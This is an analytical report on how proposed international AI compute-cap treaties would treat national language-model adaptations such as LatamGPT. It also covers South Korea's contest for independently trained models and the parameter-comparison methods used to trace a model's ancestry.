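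Once training started, the team could make only small changes that the CTB had approved in advance. The Finnish team found its data mixture by trial and error, and it could still do that on a smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter model can train on about 208 billion tokens before reaching $10^{22}$ FLOP, so the team's trials of 50 billion tokens would need no report. During the main run, the CTB could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, and could pause training if it saw worrying capabilities. Under Article XIII, it could also test the finished model. It would share everything it learned with the American and Chinese governments.

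*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text from If Anyone Builds It, would be easier on smaller states. It has the same limits, but a run would count as approved if the agency did not rule on it within 30 days or give notice that it needed longer. The agency would share information about a declared run only if it found a violation. The agency itself would approve runs, under a council of 15 members, ten of them elected to represent the world's regions.

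### Could language adaptation get an exemption?

Article IV lets the CTB authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. A carveout could allow a run above $10^{24}$ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. The United States and China could each veto any carveout.

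Language adaptation isn't among the examples, but the list is open, so the director-general could add it. It's unclear how the wording applies to post-training runs between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$, such as LatamGPT, because it doesn't mention them. A presumption of approval for runs in that range might cover LatamGPT, or might apply only to runs that the draft doesn't already ban. The more sensible reading is that an agency with the power to exempt runs above $10^{24}$ can also exempt smaller ones.

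It is harder to say whether a treaty should permit continued pretraining for a national language model. Self-driving and medical systems are examples of narrow applications, and Article VIII similarly exempts research on specific applications that doesn't advance general cognitive ability. A national language model, however, is a general-purpose chatbot. Its training data may resemble that of a general capability project, as most of the Finnish mixture did, and the run may raise general ability, as Estonia's did for Apertus. An agency therefore couldn't safely exempt a run just because its sponsor called it a language project.

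However, many of these runs add little or nothing to a model's general ability, and an agency that had the data, the code and the checkpoints could verify this. The case for an exemption would be strongest for a run like LatamGPT's, which is slightly over the limit, uses mostly regional text if Vladimir Araujo's description is right, and builds on a base model that newer ones have surpassed. Under the companion text, the council would decide on exemptions by a two-thirds majority, so Chile could win one even if the United States or China objected.

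A government could ask for a higher limit instead of an exemption. The director-general can change the thresholds immediately, for thirty days, but only when waiting would create a security risk, so that procedure is suited to lowering the limits. Raising the post-training limit to $1.3\times10^{23}$ would need the ordinary process, in which each of the two powers has a veto.

### Do successive runs on one model add up?

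The articles limit each training run, and none of them requires adding up successive runs on the same model. The notes on Article II are less consistent, because they describe the limits in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", which seems to mean a sum over the model's whole history.

Scher and colleagues can't have meant a full sum to apply to old models. Llama 3.1 70B has already used $6.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so any further training would put the total over $10^{24}$, and the separate allowance for post-training would be useless. MIRI's explanation of the thresholds confirms that people could post-train such models with up to $10^{23}$ FLOP, but it doesn't make clear whether that limit applies to each run or to everyone's post-training of the model combined.

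If the allowance is for each run, LatamGPT's team could train on 150 billion tokens, stop, and apply again for the other 150 billion. Each half would take $6.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. This isn't much of a loophole for a declared project, because inspectors would see both applications and could refuse the second. Splitting the training into thirteen runs of about 23 billion tokens would be more of a problem, because each run would stay below $10^{22}$ FLOP and no one would have to report any of them under Article IV. If the team used more than 16 H100-class chips, it would still have to put them in a monitored facility, where inspectors might notice the repeated runs.

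This could happen without any intent to evade the rules. For example, Domyn's continued pretraining of Domyn-Large took about $8\times10^{22}$ FLOP, so that run could get approval on its own, even though Domyn had made the model by cutting down one trained in a much larger run.

A single allowance for each base model, shared by everyone who trains it further, would be too strict. Runs the size of Finland's and Singapore's on the same Llama model would together use $1.5\times10^{23}$ FLOP, so whichever country trained second would exceed the limit because of the other's run. Compute would have to be added up separately along each line of descent, from the base model to an adapted version and any models built on that version. The draft contains no such rule.

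The definitions do combine separate attempts in one case. A "large-scale" search over training settings counts as a training run if it updates parameters. The Estonian team's experiments used nearly $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP in total, so if the CTB treated them as one search, Estonia would need approval after all.

Some changes to a model don't count towards the FLOP limit. Adding a chat vector, as the Estonian team did, doesn't appear to be a training run, since that step doesn't optimise the parameters. Several teams could in principle train the same base model separately, each within the limit, and combine their parameters in a similar way. The limit wouldn't prevent this, but only testing would show how much of each team's improvement the combined model would keep.

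### Other proposals

Most other proposals don't address adapted models in this much detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds thresholds in only four: MIRI's and those by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti, and Aguirre. The other four concentrate on verification and don't specify thresholds.

| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Separate limit for post-training |
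|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ | ban above $10^{23}$ |
| Al Ramiah | $10^{25}$ | none | none |
| Miotti | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | regulated, but no figure |
| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | none |

If each run counts on its own, all three reference runs would be legal under the three proposals other than MIRI's, and none would be large enough to need a licence. Including the base model's training changes the result only for Colosseum, whose total would be $2.3$ to $2.4\times10^{25}$ FLOP. It would then be banned under Al Ramiah's limit and need a licence or monitoring under Miotti's and Aguirre's. LatamGPT, at $6.4\times10^{24}$ FLOP including its base, would remain below all of these limits. For most language projects, the choice of treaty therefore matters more than how training is counted.

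The conditional AI safety treaty leaves the counting method open. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends that government AI safety institutes choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it. The paper mentions the disagreement over whether thresholds should include post-training but doesn't resolve it, and its recommendations have no provision for models derived from older ones. Crossing the threshold would lead to audits instead of a ban. The institutes would test the model during development, and states would have to pause the work if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. A project like LatamGPT could therefore continue at any size if it passed the tests. But few countries have such an institute, so Chile might depend on another country's.

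Earlier proposals had much lower thresholds, some low enough to cover small language projects. Scholefield and colleagues list $10^{21}$ FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, $10^{23}$ from Bilge, $10^{24}$ from Trager and colleagues, and $10^{25}$ from the campaign group PauseAI. Estonia's run used more than twice the lowest of these. Bilge would have reserved development above $10^{23}$ for a joint international laboratory and banned it above $2.5\times10^{25}$. If the compute used to train the base model counted toward Bilge's threshold, every adaptation of Llama 3.1 70B would be reserved for that laboratory.

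Under the general obligations in Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would prohibit the "possession and use" of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", as well as their development. Keeping a base model above that threshold would be illegal, so the question of adapting it wouldn't arise. MIRI gave up on banning possession because so many weights are already public, and it needs a separate limit on post-training because people could keep the old models.

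At the permissive end, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would focus regulation on training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP and would not place the same burden on smaller ones. No known national adaptation comes close to that threshold, even if the compute used to train its base model is counted.

### Are MIRI's limits too low?

MIRI posted its reasoning on the forum LessWrong, where a reader commented that $10^{24}$ FLOP is far below the European and Californian thresholds. The post-training limit is even lower, at a hundredth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A co-author replied that the post was mostly about safety analysis and hoped it would also be useful to current regulators.

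MIRI points out that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research. Scaling laws predict a model's loss from the computation used to train it, but only for fixed algorithms and data, and no one can reliably predict dangerous abilities from the loss. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure them only after training, which might be too late. It therefore recommends staying well below the frontier.

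The other main argument is that algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if the agreement took effect in two years, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what a run of $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP does now. This is a good reason to set the initial limits low, but a weaker reason to keep them low, because the agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms and confine monitored runs to approved methods.

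Both arguments support the limit on new models better than the limit on adaptations. MIRI acknowledges that the effect of post-training computation on performance is poorly understood. That is a reason for caution, but it also means that $10^{23}$ is close to a guess. MIRI explains the purpose of the post-training limit but gives no calculation for the number. A limit of $2\times10^{23}$ would have the same rationale and would let LatamGPT apply for approval. MIRI isn't committed to its numbers and expects negotiators to revise them.

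Another LessWrong reader objected that a treaty should be designed around what states can enforce. The post-training limit is weak on this point. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that wouldn't need monitoring, would take two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP but only about ten weeks to reach $10^{23}$. A group willing to break the rules could exceed the post-training limit within a few months on unmonitored hardware, while a state project on 128 chips would have to comply.

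Compute limits could also harm people who aren't near the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning from Puri that lowering the limits far enough to stop attacks with small AI systems would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses. MIRI accepts that limits set too low would waste a great deal of value, but replies that people could keep using existing models, fine-tune them within the limit, and train small ones freely.

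That reply is less convincing for countries whose languages the existing models handle badly. Amharic speakers, for example, would keep a model that works poorly in their language, while English speakers would keep one that already works well. Because tokenizers tend to split Amharic into more tokens, a training run within the limit might also cover much less text. Domyn could keep Colosseum because it was finished before the agreement, but a country that wanted to train a similar model a year later could not. States that expected such a treaty would therefore have a strong incentive to complete their large runs first.

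Scholefield and colleagues think the most promising incentives for states to join a treaty are trade and a share in the benefits of AI. For a language project, sharing the benefits could mean a supervised international training run, under one of MIRI's exemptions, that improves a model in many neglected languages at once. This would help a country that wants a model with better Amharic or Quechua, but a country that wants to control its own model would still have to ask permission to change it.

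## How did South Korea decide which national models were trained from scratch?

A treaty that sets different limits for new models and adaptations needs officials who can tell the two apart. South Korea's science ministry had to make this distinction in January 2026, in a contest for state support that excluded models derived from foreign ones. It cleared Upstage, a startup that another company's chief executive had accused of copying a Chinese model, but removed Naver Cloud, which had used parameters from a different Chinese model to process images. The ministry didn't explain exactly what it required until it announced the results.

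### The contest and its rules

The government announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. It wanted a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign laboratory. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament with a total budget of about $350 million. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. Every six months it would drop the weakest team and give the others more resources. Support in the first round included the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips, shared among three of the teams, and about $45 million of data.

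The ministry accepted only models that a team had developed in Korea from design through pretraining, and ruled out models fine-tuned from foreign systems, according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026). LatamGPT, SEA-LION and the other adaptations described so far would not have qualified. But the guidelines didn't explicitly require teams to build every component from scratch, so it was unclear whether a team that designed and pretrained its own language model could borrow a smaller part from someone else. The ministry was still declining to clarify this when AJP's article appeared, the day before the first results.

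### Upstage and the LayerNorm comparison

The five teams presented their models on December 30, 2025. Two days later Seok-hyun Ko, who runs the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters and found them 96.8 percent similar in some sections, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

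Solar and GLM-4.5-Air have similar designs, which gave some reason for suspicion. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 12 billion of its 102 billion parameters per token. It selects 8 of 128 "experts" for each token and adds one that is always on. The report acknowledges that this arrangement is close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Solar and GLM-4.5-Air also both pass 4,096 numbers per token from layer to layer, so anyone can compare their LayerNorm parameters one by one.

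LayerNorm is a step that keeps the numbers inside a model from growing or shrinking too much between layers. In the version that both models use, the software divides each number by the typical size of the whole list and then multiplies it by a learned parameter $\gamma_i$:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}},$$

where $d$ is 4,096. The LayerNorm parameters are these $\gamma$ values. Developers usually start them all at 1, and in most language models they stay largely positive throughout training.

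Ko's measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

It equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. The trouble is that lists of positive numbers with similar values all point in roughly the same direction, whatever their pattern. Take $a = (0.8,\ 1.0,\ 1.2)$ and $b = (1.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.8)$. One rises and the other falls, yet

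$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{0.96 + 1.00 + 0.96}{3.08} \approx 0.95.$$

Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's average before making the same comparison. Both averages here are 1, so subtracting them leaves $(-0.2,\ 0,\ 0.2)$ and $(0.2,\ 0,\ -0.2)$. These are exact opposites, so the correlation is $-1$, even though the original lists have a cosine similarity of 95 percent.

The same arithmetic shows what score to expect from unrelated models. If the values in both lists spread around their average by a fraction $c$ of that average, and the lists have a Pearson correlation of $r$, then

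$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{1 + r c^2}{1 + c^2}.$$

With a spread of 20 percent, unrelated lists ($r = 0$) score 0.96, and no pair can score below 0.92. With a spread of about 18 percent, unrelated lists would score the 96.8 percent that Ko reported.

Upstage responded on January 2 with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed online. It showed its training logs and checkpoints, according to Digital Today. Such records are stronger evidence than a similarity score. For example, the log of a run that starts from random parameters should begin with a loss of about 12.2, the value for uniform random guessing over a vocabulary of Solar's size.

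Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, also compared the tokenizers. Solar's has about 196,000 tokens and GLM's about 150,000. They share about 80,000, or 41 percent of Solar's vocabulary. Kim said tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70 percent. If he had measured against GLM's smaller vocabulary, the overlap would have been 53 percent, still well below that level.

He argued less convincingly that, because the LayerNorm parameters make up about 0.0004 percent of Solar, the other 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models. The small share is a good reason not to infer copying from LayerNorm alone, but it isn't evidence about the rest of the model.

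Ko apologised on January 3. He said he had wanted to raise the matter quickly because the model was under national discussion, and had published before doing further checks. His company, Sionic AI, then published *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which reanalysed the parameters and added a model known to descend from GLM and one unrelated to it.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
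|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | disputed | 0.95 on average, 0.99 in the closest layer | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | fine-tuned from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | independent | 0.99 in the closest layer | 0.02 |

GLM is as similar to Phi as it is to Solar when measured by cosine similarity in the closest layer. Pearson correlation distinguishes the fine-tuned model from the other two. Sionic AI also checked whether each layer of Solar was closer to the same-numbered layer of GLM than to GLM's other layers, as it should be if one model came from the other. The average cosine similarity was almost the same for matching layers (0.950) as for the rest (0.940).

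This reanalysis rebuts the accusation but doesn't prove that Upstage started from random parameters. INTELLECT-3 was fine-tuned from GLM, and its LayerNorm parameters barely differed from GLM's, but a team that reset these parameters, or trained for trillions of tokens after copying, might leave a much weaker trace. Sionic AI accepts that LayerNorm alone can't show where a model came from, and recommends tests that use more of the model. The evidence that Upstage did train from scratch came from its records.

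Upstage chose what to show at the January 2 session, which made it closer to a disclosure than an audit. But the ministry also had ten outside specialists examine the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry concluded that every team except Naver had designed its model and trained the parameters itself.

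That conclusion covered SK Telecom too. Critics had pointed out similarities between the code for its model and DeepSeek's, and the company replied that this code runs the model and has no bearing on how the parameters were learned. In a briefing that Inven Global translated in *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry said that Upstage and SK Telecom had fallen short in crediting other people's work. It treated this as an ethical lapse that didn't affect whether they passed.

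A model with entirely new parameters can still depend heavily on older models. Upstage used other developers' open models to generate 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text, almost a quarter of Solar's pretraining data. Synthetic text made up as much as 64 percent of the mixture in the later phases. The contest evidently allowed this, although Solar must have acquired some of those models' knowledge and tendencies from the text.

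### Naver's image encoder

Naver's case concerned a vision encoder, a separate neural network that turns an image into lists of numbers a language model can process. The disputed model was HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, one of two Naver had presented. Analysts found a cosine similarity of 99.5 percent between its vision encoder and that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL, and Naver acknowledged that it had used Qwen's encoder and parameters.

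Without Naver's admission, the 99.5 percent score would need the same scrutiny as Ko's 96.8 percent, because AJP doesn't say which parameters the analysts compared. Most of an encoder's parameters are in large matrices that contain both positive and negative values. Unrelated models should score close to 0 on those matrices, so 99.5 percent there would be very strong evidence.

Naver defended itself by distinguishing the encoder from the core language model. Digital Today reported that the company said it had developed the core model from scratch with its own technology, and compared the encoder to an "optic nerve" that converts visual input into usable signals. Naver had its own vision technology, but had chosen Qwen's encoder because other developers' tools already worked with it. The licence allowed this use, and Naver said it could switch to its own encoder if licensing became a problem.

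The ministry removed Naver on January 15. It accepted that the encoders had no licensing restrictions, but said Naver had failed the minimum requirement to start from newly initialised parameters and train them itself. BizHankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated, the Decisive Factors in the National Representative AI Selection* reports that the second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, compared using existing parameters to "free-riding" on someone else's training. The ministry said Naver had never asked in advance whether it could use an outside encoder. Naver explained only after the evaluation had finished that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small. It accepted the decision and chose not to compete for the vacant place.

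Under the resulting rule, as Kan and colleagues summarise it, a team could use a foreign architecture but had to initialise and train every component itself, including auxiliary ones like encoders. They think the government was unclear beforehand and settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. That criticism seems fair, because a company reading "from design through pretraining" in July 2025 could reasonably have thought it referred only to the language model. Still, anyone could have guessed that using Qwen's trained parameters was risky in a contest about independence from foreign models.

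The ministry's explanation also leaves unclear whether a team may use outside parameters if it trains them further, as in continued pretraining. In the briefing, officials first said that a team must initialise the parameters and then train them. Asked whether outside encoders were always forbidden, they said the problem was that Naver had used the parameters "as-is", without updating them. A team that trained Qwen's encoder further would still fail the first test but might pass the second.

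Naver's report suggests that the company did train the encoder further. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) says the encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it could learn to recognise Korean landmarks and read dense Korean text. The 99.5 percent similarity is also slightly more consistent with further training than with a frozen copy, which should match exactly. The ministry may have been describing a different model, since it referred to video and audio encoders and the 32B model's report describes only a vision encoder. Naver's main entry, described in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), was a different model with encoders for both images and sound.

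If the 32B report is accurate, Naver did to Qwen's encoder roughly what Chile did to Llama, and the ministry didn't count the result as Naver's own. Ryu's comments at the briefing support this strict reading, because he said a team using an open model should have completely reset the model's parameters and rebuilt them with its own data. But the ministry also promised to score later rounds by how much of the training a team had done itself. That would make originality a matter of degree rather than pass or fail, as it was in the January decision.

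### The August 2026 round

The ministry had also eliminated NC AI in January because of its scores, so it held an extra competition for the fourth place. Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 employees, won it. In August the ministry eliminated Motif too and kept SK Telecom, Upstage and LG, although Motif had the best benchmark results. The ministry later published the total scores, which were 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*).

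Originality doesn't seem to have decided this round. 이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* that the expert panel credited Motif with developing everything itself, from the architecture to the low-level code that runs on the chips. Motif lost because experts and users, who together controlled 60 of the 100 points, ranked it last. Kan and colleagues criticise both parts of the assessment because the users knew whose model they were testing and the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact", which may favour large companies. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with all four teams, as Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*.

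The ministry plans to cut the three teams to two before the end of 2026, according to Herald Business' *Korea's national AI race enters decisive month as second evaluation looms*, though it may change the format again. Officials doubt that dividing chips among several teams makes sense and have discussed concentrating on one large model, as Money Today reported in *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026). In September, Naver's consortium won state support through a separate project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

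Upstage's entry in the August round shows how hard it is to decide whether a model was trained from scratch, even when the company is open about its methods. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage copied 5.69 billion parameters from its first Solar model into the new one, set the rest to random values, and trained the model on about 12 trillion tokens. Ryu's demand for a complete reset, taken literally, would exclude this model, but his reason for the demand would not, because Upstage was reusing its own training.

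The copied parameters make up 2.3 percent of the new model's 250 billion parameters, but about 38 percent of the 15 billion that the model uses for any one token. The second share is larger because Upstage copied components that process every token, such as the vocabulary lists and much of the attention mechanism, while most of the new parameters belong to experts that are inactive for most tokens.

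The copied parameters also sped up early training. In a test on a slightly smaller model, the version with copied parameters needed 12.6 billion tokens to reach a loss that the other version reached after 21.5 billion. Upstage doesn't show whether the advantage lasted. If it saved only those 9 billion tokens, the saving would be less than 0.1% of the full training run.

### The opposite incentive under a training cap

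Korean teams received chips and money for making new models, so they wanted to show that their parameters weren't derived from anyone else's. If a treaty banned new training but allowed developers to keep adjusting existing models, a state would want to show that its model was derived from an existing one. It would name the base model and point to the similarities. Matching parameters, which led to Naver's elimination, would then be evidence in the developer's favor.

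A developer's account of a model's origins and a comparison of its parameters with an older model's would be poor evidence that a training run was permissible, because they can show a link between the two models without showing how much training followed. Upstage could truthfully say that it built Solar Open 2 partly from Solar Open 1, and a comparison of the copied parameters might confirm it. An inspector who checked only for that link would approve the run, even though by the usual formula it took about $1.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP, more than eight times as much as LatamGPT's, and produced a model that was almost entirely new.

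As in South Korea, MIRI's draft treaty would create an incentive to describe some runs, such as LatamGPT's, as training from scratch, because its limit for new models is ten times its limit for post-training. Upstage would gain nothing from describing Solar Open 2 either way, because the model is slightly over the limit for new models.

Korea also had advantages that treaty inspectors might lack. Developers could download the models and check them for copying, and Ko made his accusation within two days of the public presentation. Upstage had a strong incentive to open its logs quickly because a decision on its funding was two weeks away. A state hiding a large run would keep its parameters private and might not volunteer its records, so inspectors would need a right to see both.

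## Can the finished weights show where a model came from?

Inspectors can trace a model to its base if they can compare the two models' parameters directly. In published trials, the best methods identified every model that developers had built on another, even after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, and never linked unrelated models. Treaty inspectors could therefore check whether a national model descends from the base its makers name. But they couldn't use the same comparison to tell whether the makers had trained it on 100 billion tokens or a trillion.

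### Why ancestry leaves a trace

Further training usually moves a model's parameters a short distance compared with the distance between two unrelated models. In an example from *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of ways to merge fine-tuned models, the original model's parameters formed a vector of length 1,427, and fine-tuning moved them by 6.34, less than half a percent. Two unrelated models of that length would typically be about 2,000 apart ($\sqrt{2}\times1{,}427$), because unrelated vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. This holds for most parameters, but not for the mostly positive LayerNorm values in the dispute over Upstage's model. Continued pretraining also starts from the original model's parameters, but moves them further than fine-tuning does.

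The order of the units, or neurons, inside a model is a more lasting trace. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, and their order doesn't affect the model's answers. The random starting weights largely determine what each neuron comes to respond to, and further training adjusts the neurons without reordering them. Neuron 700 in a layer of LatamGPT should therefore still resemble neuron 700 in the same layer of Llama, while in an unrelated model the most similar neuron could be anywhere in the layer. Even with only 20 neurons, the probability that the best matches would all fall in the original order by chance is 1 in $20!$, or about $4\times10^{-19}$.

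### Tests that use only the model's answers

Someone who can only question a model has much weaker evidence, though it is sometimes enough. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe how critics asked the model Llama3-V about rare Chinese oracle-bone inscriptions, and its answers helped link it to another model, MiniCPM. But this works only if the base model can answer questions that few other models can, and the critics think to ask them. On ordinary open-ended questions, models with different origins often give nearly identical answers.

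*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that pairs of models give to the next token. By this measure, Code Llama was further from its base, Llama 2, than two models trained from separate random starts were from each other. National projects are likely to produce models that also look unrelated to their bases, because they aim to change the model's answers. Comparing answers alone might help inspectors choose which models to examine, but it couldn't settle a dispute about where a model came from.

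### A test with an exact error rate

With access to the parameters, Zhu and colleagues can calculate a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the two models were independent. They count models as independent if they started from separately drawn random parameters, even if both then trained on the same text.

The method relies on the order of the neurons. The researchers make $T$ copies of one model with its neurons in random order and measure how similar each copy is to the other model. If the models are independent, the true order should do no better than the shuffled ones. Writing $\phi$ for the similarity with the true order and $\phi_t$ for the similarity with shuffle $t$, the p-value is essentially

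$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi_t \ge \phi\}}{T+1}.$$

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get stronger evidence without millions of shuffles, the researchers also use a faster version of the test. It pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, using each neuron once, and then measures how closely the pairing follows the original numbering. They use statistical theory to calculate a p-value for each layer, then combine these into one result.

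They tried this on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. The faster version identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, about the smallest number the software could store. One of the related models was Llemma, a model for mathematics. They put its training beyond Llama 2 at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5 percent of Llama 2's own training. That share is larger than Colosseum's in any published account and exceeds the European Commission's one-third threshold.

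The test can also distinguish between model generations from the same developer. It linked a leaked 70-billion-parameter Mistral model to Llama 2 70B, but found no link between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. An inspector could use it to check which Llama model a project started from.

To check whether training on the same text makes models grow alike, Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts. The test found no link between them at any of four points up to 18 billion tokens. That is a short run for a language model, so the result doesn't rule out convergence over trillions of tokens. Other researchers have made many comparisons of finished models, and those are more reassuring on this point.

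The exact error rate is guaranteed only if the two models have the same architecture and the training method treats all neurons alike, as common methods do. The guarantee also assumes that nobody has rearranged the model after training.

### Aligning two models before comparing them

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, use a method that needs no assumption about neuron order, because it first works out how the two models line up. Each position in the list of numbers that a model stores for a token corresponds to one of the model's internal dimensions. The researchers take the tokens that both vocabularies contain and compare every dimension of one model with every dimension of the other. If $C_{k,l}$ is the cosine similarity between dimension $k$ of one and dimension $l$ of the other, they look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that maximises

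$$\sum_k |C_{k,\pi(k)}|.$$

Finding the best pairing is called the assignment problem, because it has the same form as assigning workers to jobs to maximize total output. Standard software solves it exactly. The pairing works well even with only about 100 shared tokens, so a national project's model could still be tested if the project had replaced most of its tokenizer.

The researchers then compare the matrices that control attention, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ be the same attention matrix from the two models, arranged so that each row belongs to one internal dimension and the paired dimensions are in the same order. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ are tables showing how strongly each row resembles every other row within its own model. CKA subtracts averages from both tables and then measures how similar they are:

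$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}.$$

Here $\langle K,L\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A score of 1 means the tables have the same pattern. Comparing tables instead of the matrices themselves helps because rotating the columns of $X$ changes its numbers but leaves $K$ unchanged.

The basic form of CKA has a flaw much like the one in the LayerNorm comparison. The diagonal of each table contains each row's similarity to itself, which is always positive, so even unrelated models get a substantial score. Zeng and colleagues use an "unbiased" version that leaves out the diagonal and corrects for what remains. For models with heavy continued pretraining, this correction increased the gap between their average score and the average for unrelated models from about 11 standard deviations to about 218.

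CKA also has a known weakness with orthogonal matrices, whose rows are perpendicular and of length one. Min and Wang point out in *DOCS* that its ordinary linear form gives any two of them the same score, however different they are. This happens because $K$ and $L$ are identical for such matrices. The low scores for unrelated models in the *AWM* experiments suggest that real attention matrices aren't close to orthogonal.

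Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 150 pairs of models. Sixty pairs were related, ten for each of six kinds of change, including continued pretraining, reinforcement learning and the removal of parameters. The other 90 were unrelated. The researchers compared their method with HuRef, an earlier method from the same group that also uses parameters, and REEF, which compares the models' internal activity as they process text.

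| Method | AUC | Related pairs found with at most 1% false positives | The same, for continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AWM* | 1.000 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 87% | 5 of 10 |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30% | 2 of 10 |

AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, there are 5,400 such comparisons, of which HuRef got about 230 wrong and REEF about 1,200.

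A false positive is an unrelated pair of models that a test identifies as related. REEF's scores would produce many false positives. It scored Llama 2 13B and OpenLLaMA 13B, two independent models, as 96 percent similar, so a government relying on it could easily accuse an honest developer. The highest *AWM* score for any unrelated pair was 1.5 percent, while two Korean adaptations of Llama 2 scored 96.8 and 97.8 percent against their bases.

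The perfect result still leaves some uncertainty. A test with a true false-positive rate of 3 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of making no mistakes on 90 independent pairs, and these pairs were not fully independent because they came from only 20 models. The wide gap between the two groups is better evidence than the perfect AUC.

In the longest run in the trial, Alibaba continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter base on 5.5 trillion tokens to make Qwen2.5-Coder. By the usual formula, that took about $2.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, more than twice MIRI's proposed limit for post-training. *AWM* still identified the base easily, but HuRef's score for the pair was about the same as for unrelated models. All the language projects with published token counts used far less text, so their ancestry should be easier to confirm.

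### A test based on rotations

Zhang and Goldstein's method, first released in August 2025, also compares the lists of numbers for shared tokens, but it gives a p-value. They explain that ancestry persists in the orientation of a model's internal dimensions, not only in the order of its neurons. If someone rotated all of those dimensions together and adjusted the other parameters to match, the model would give the same answers. The loss is therefore the same in every orientation, and its gradient has no component in the direction of a rotation. As a result, training leaves the orientation roughly where the random start put it. This argument is exact only for some training algorithms. For AdamW, which many developers use, it is an approximation that worked well in the experiments.

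Suppose $E$ and $E'$ are the two models' tables of token numbers, with a row for each shared token. The method looks for the rotation or reflection $U$ that best turns one table into the other:

$$\tilde U = \arg\min_{U^\top U = I}\lVert E' - EU^\top\rVert.$$

A decomposition of the matrix $E'^\top E$ gives the answer directly. For a model and its descendant, $\tilde U$ should be close to leaving everything in place, apart from any reordering of the dimensions. For unrelated models it should be random. The researchers find the reordering that fits $\tilde U$ best and calculate a score $c$, which can be at most the number of dimensions $n$. The p-value is then approximately

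$$p \le n!\,e^{-c^2/2},$$

where $n!$ allows for the method having picked the best of all possible reorderings.

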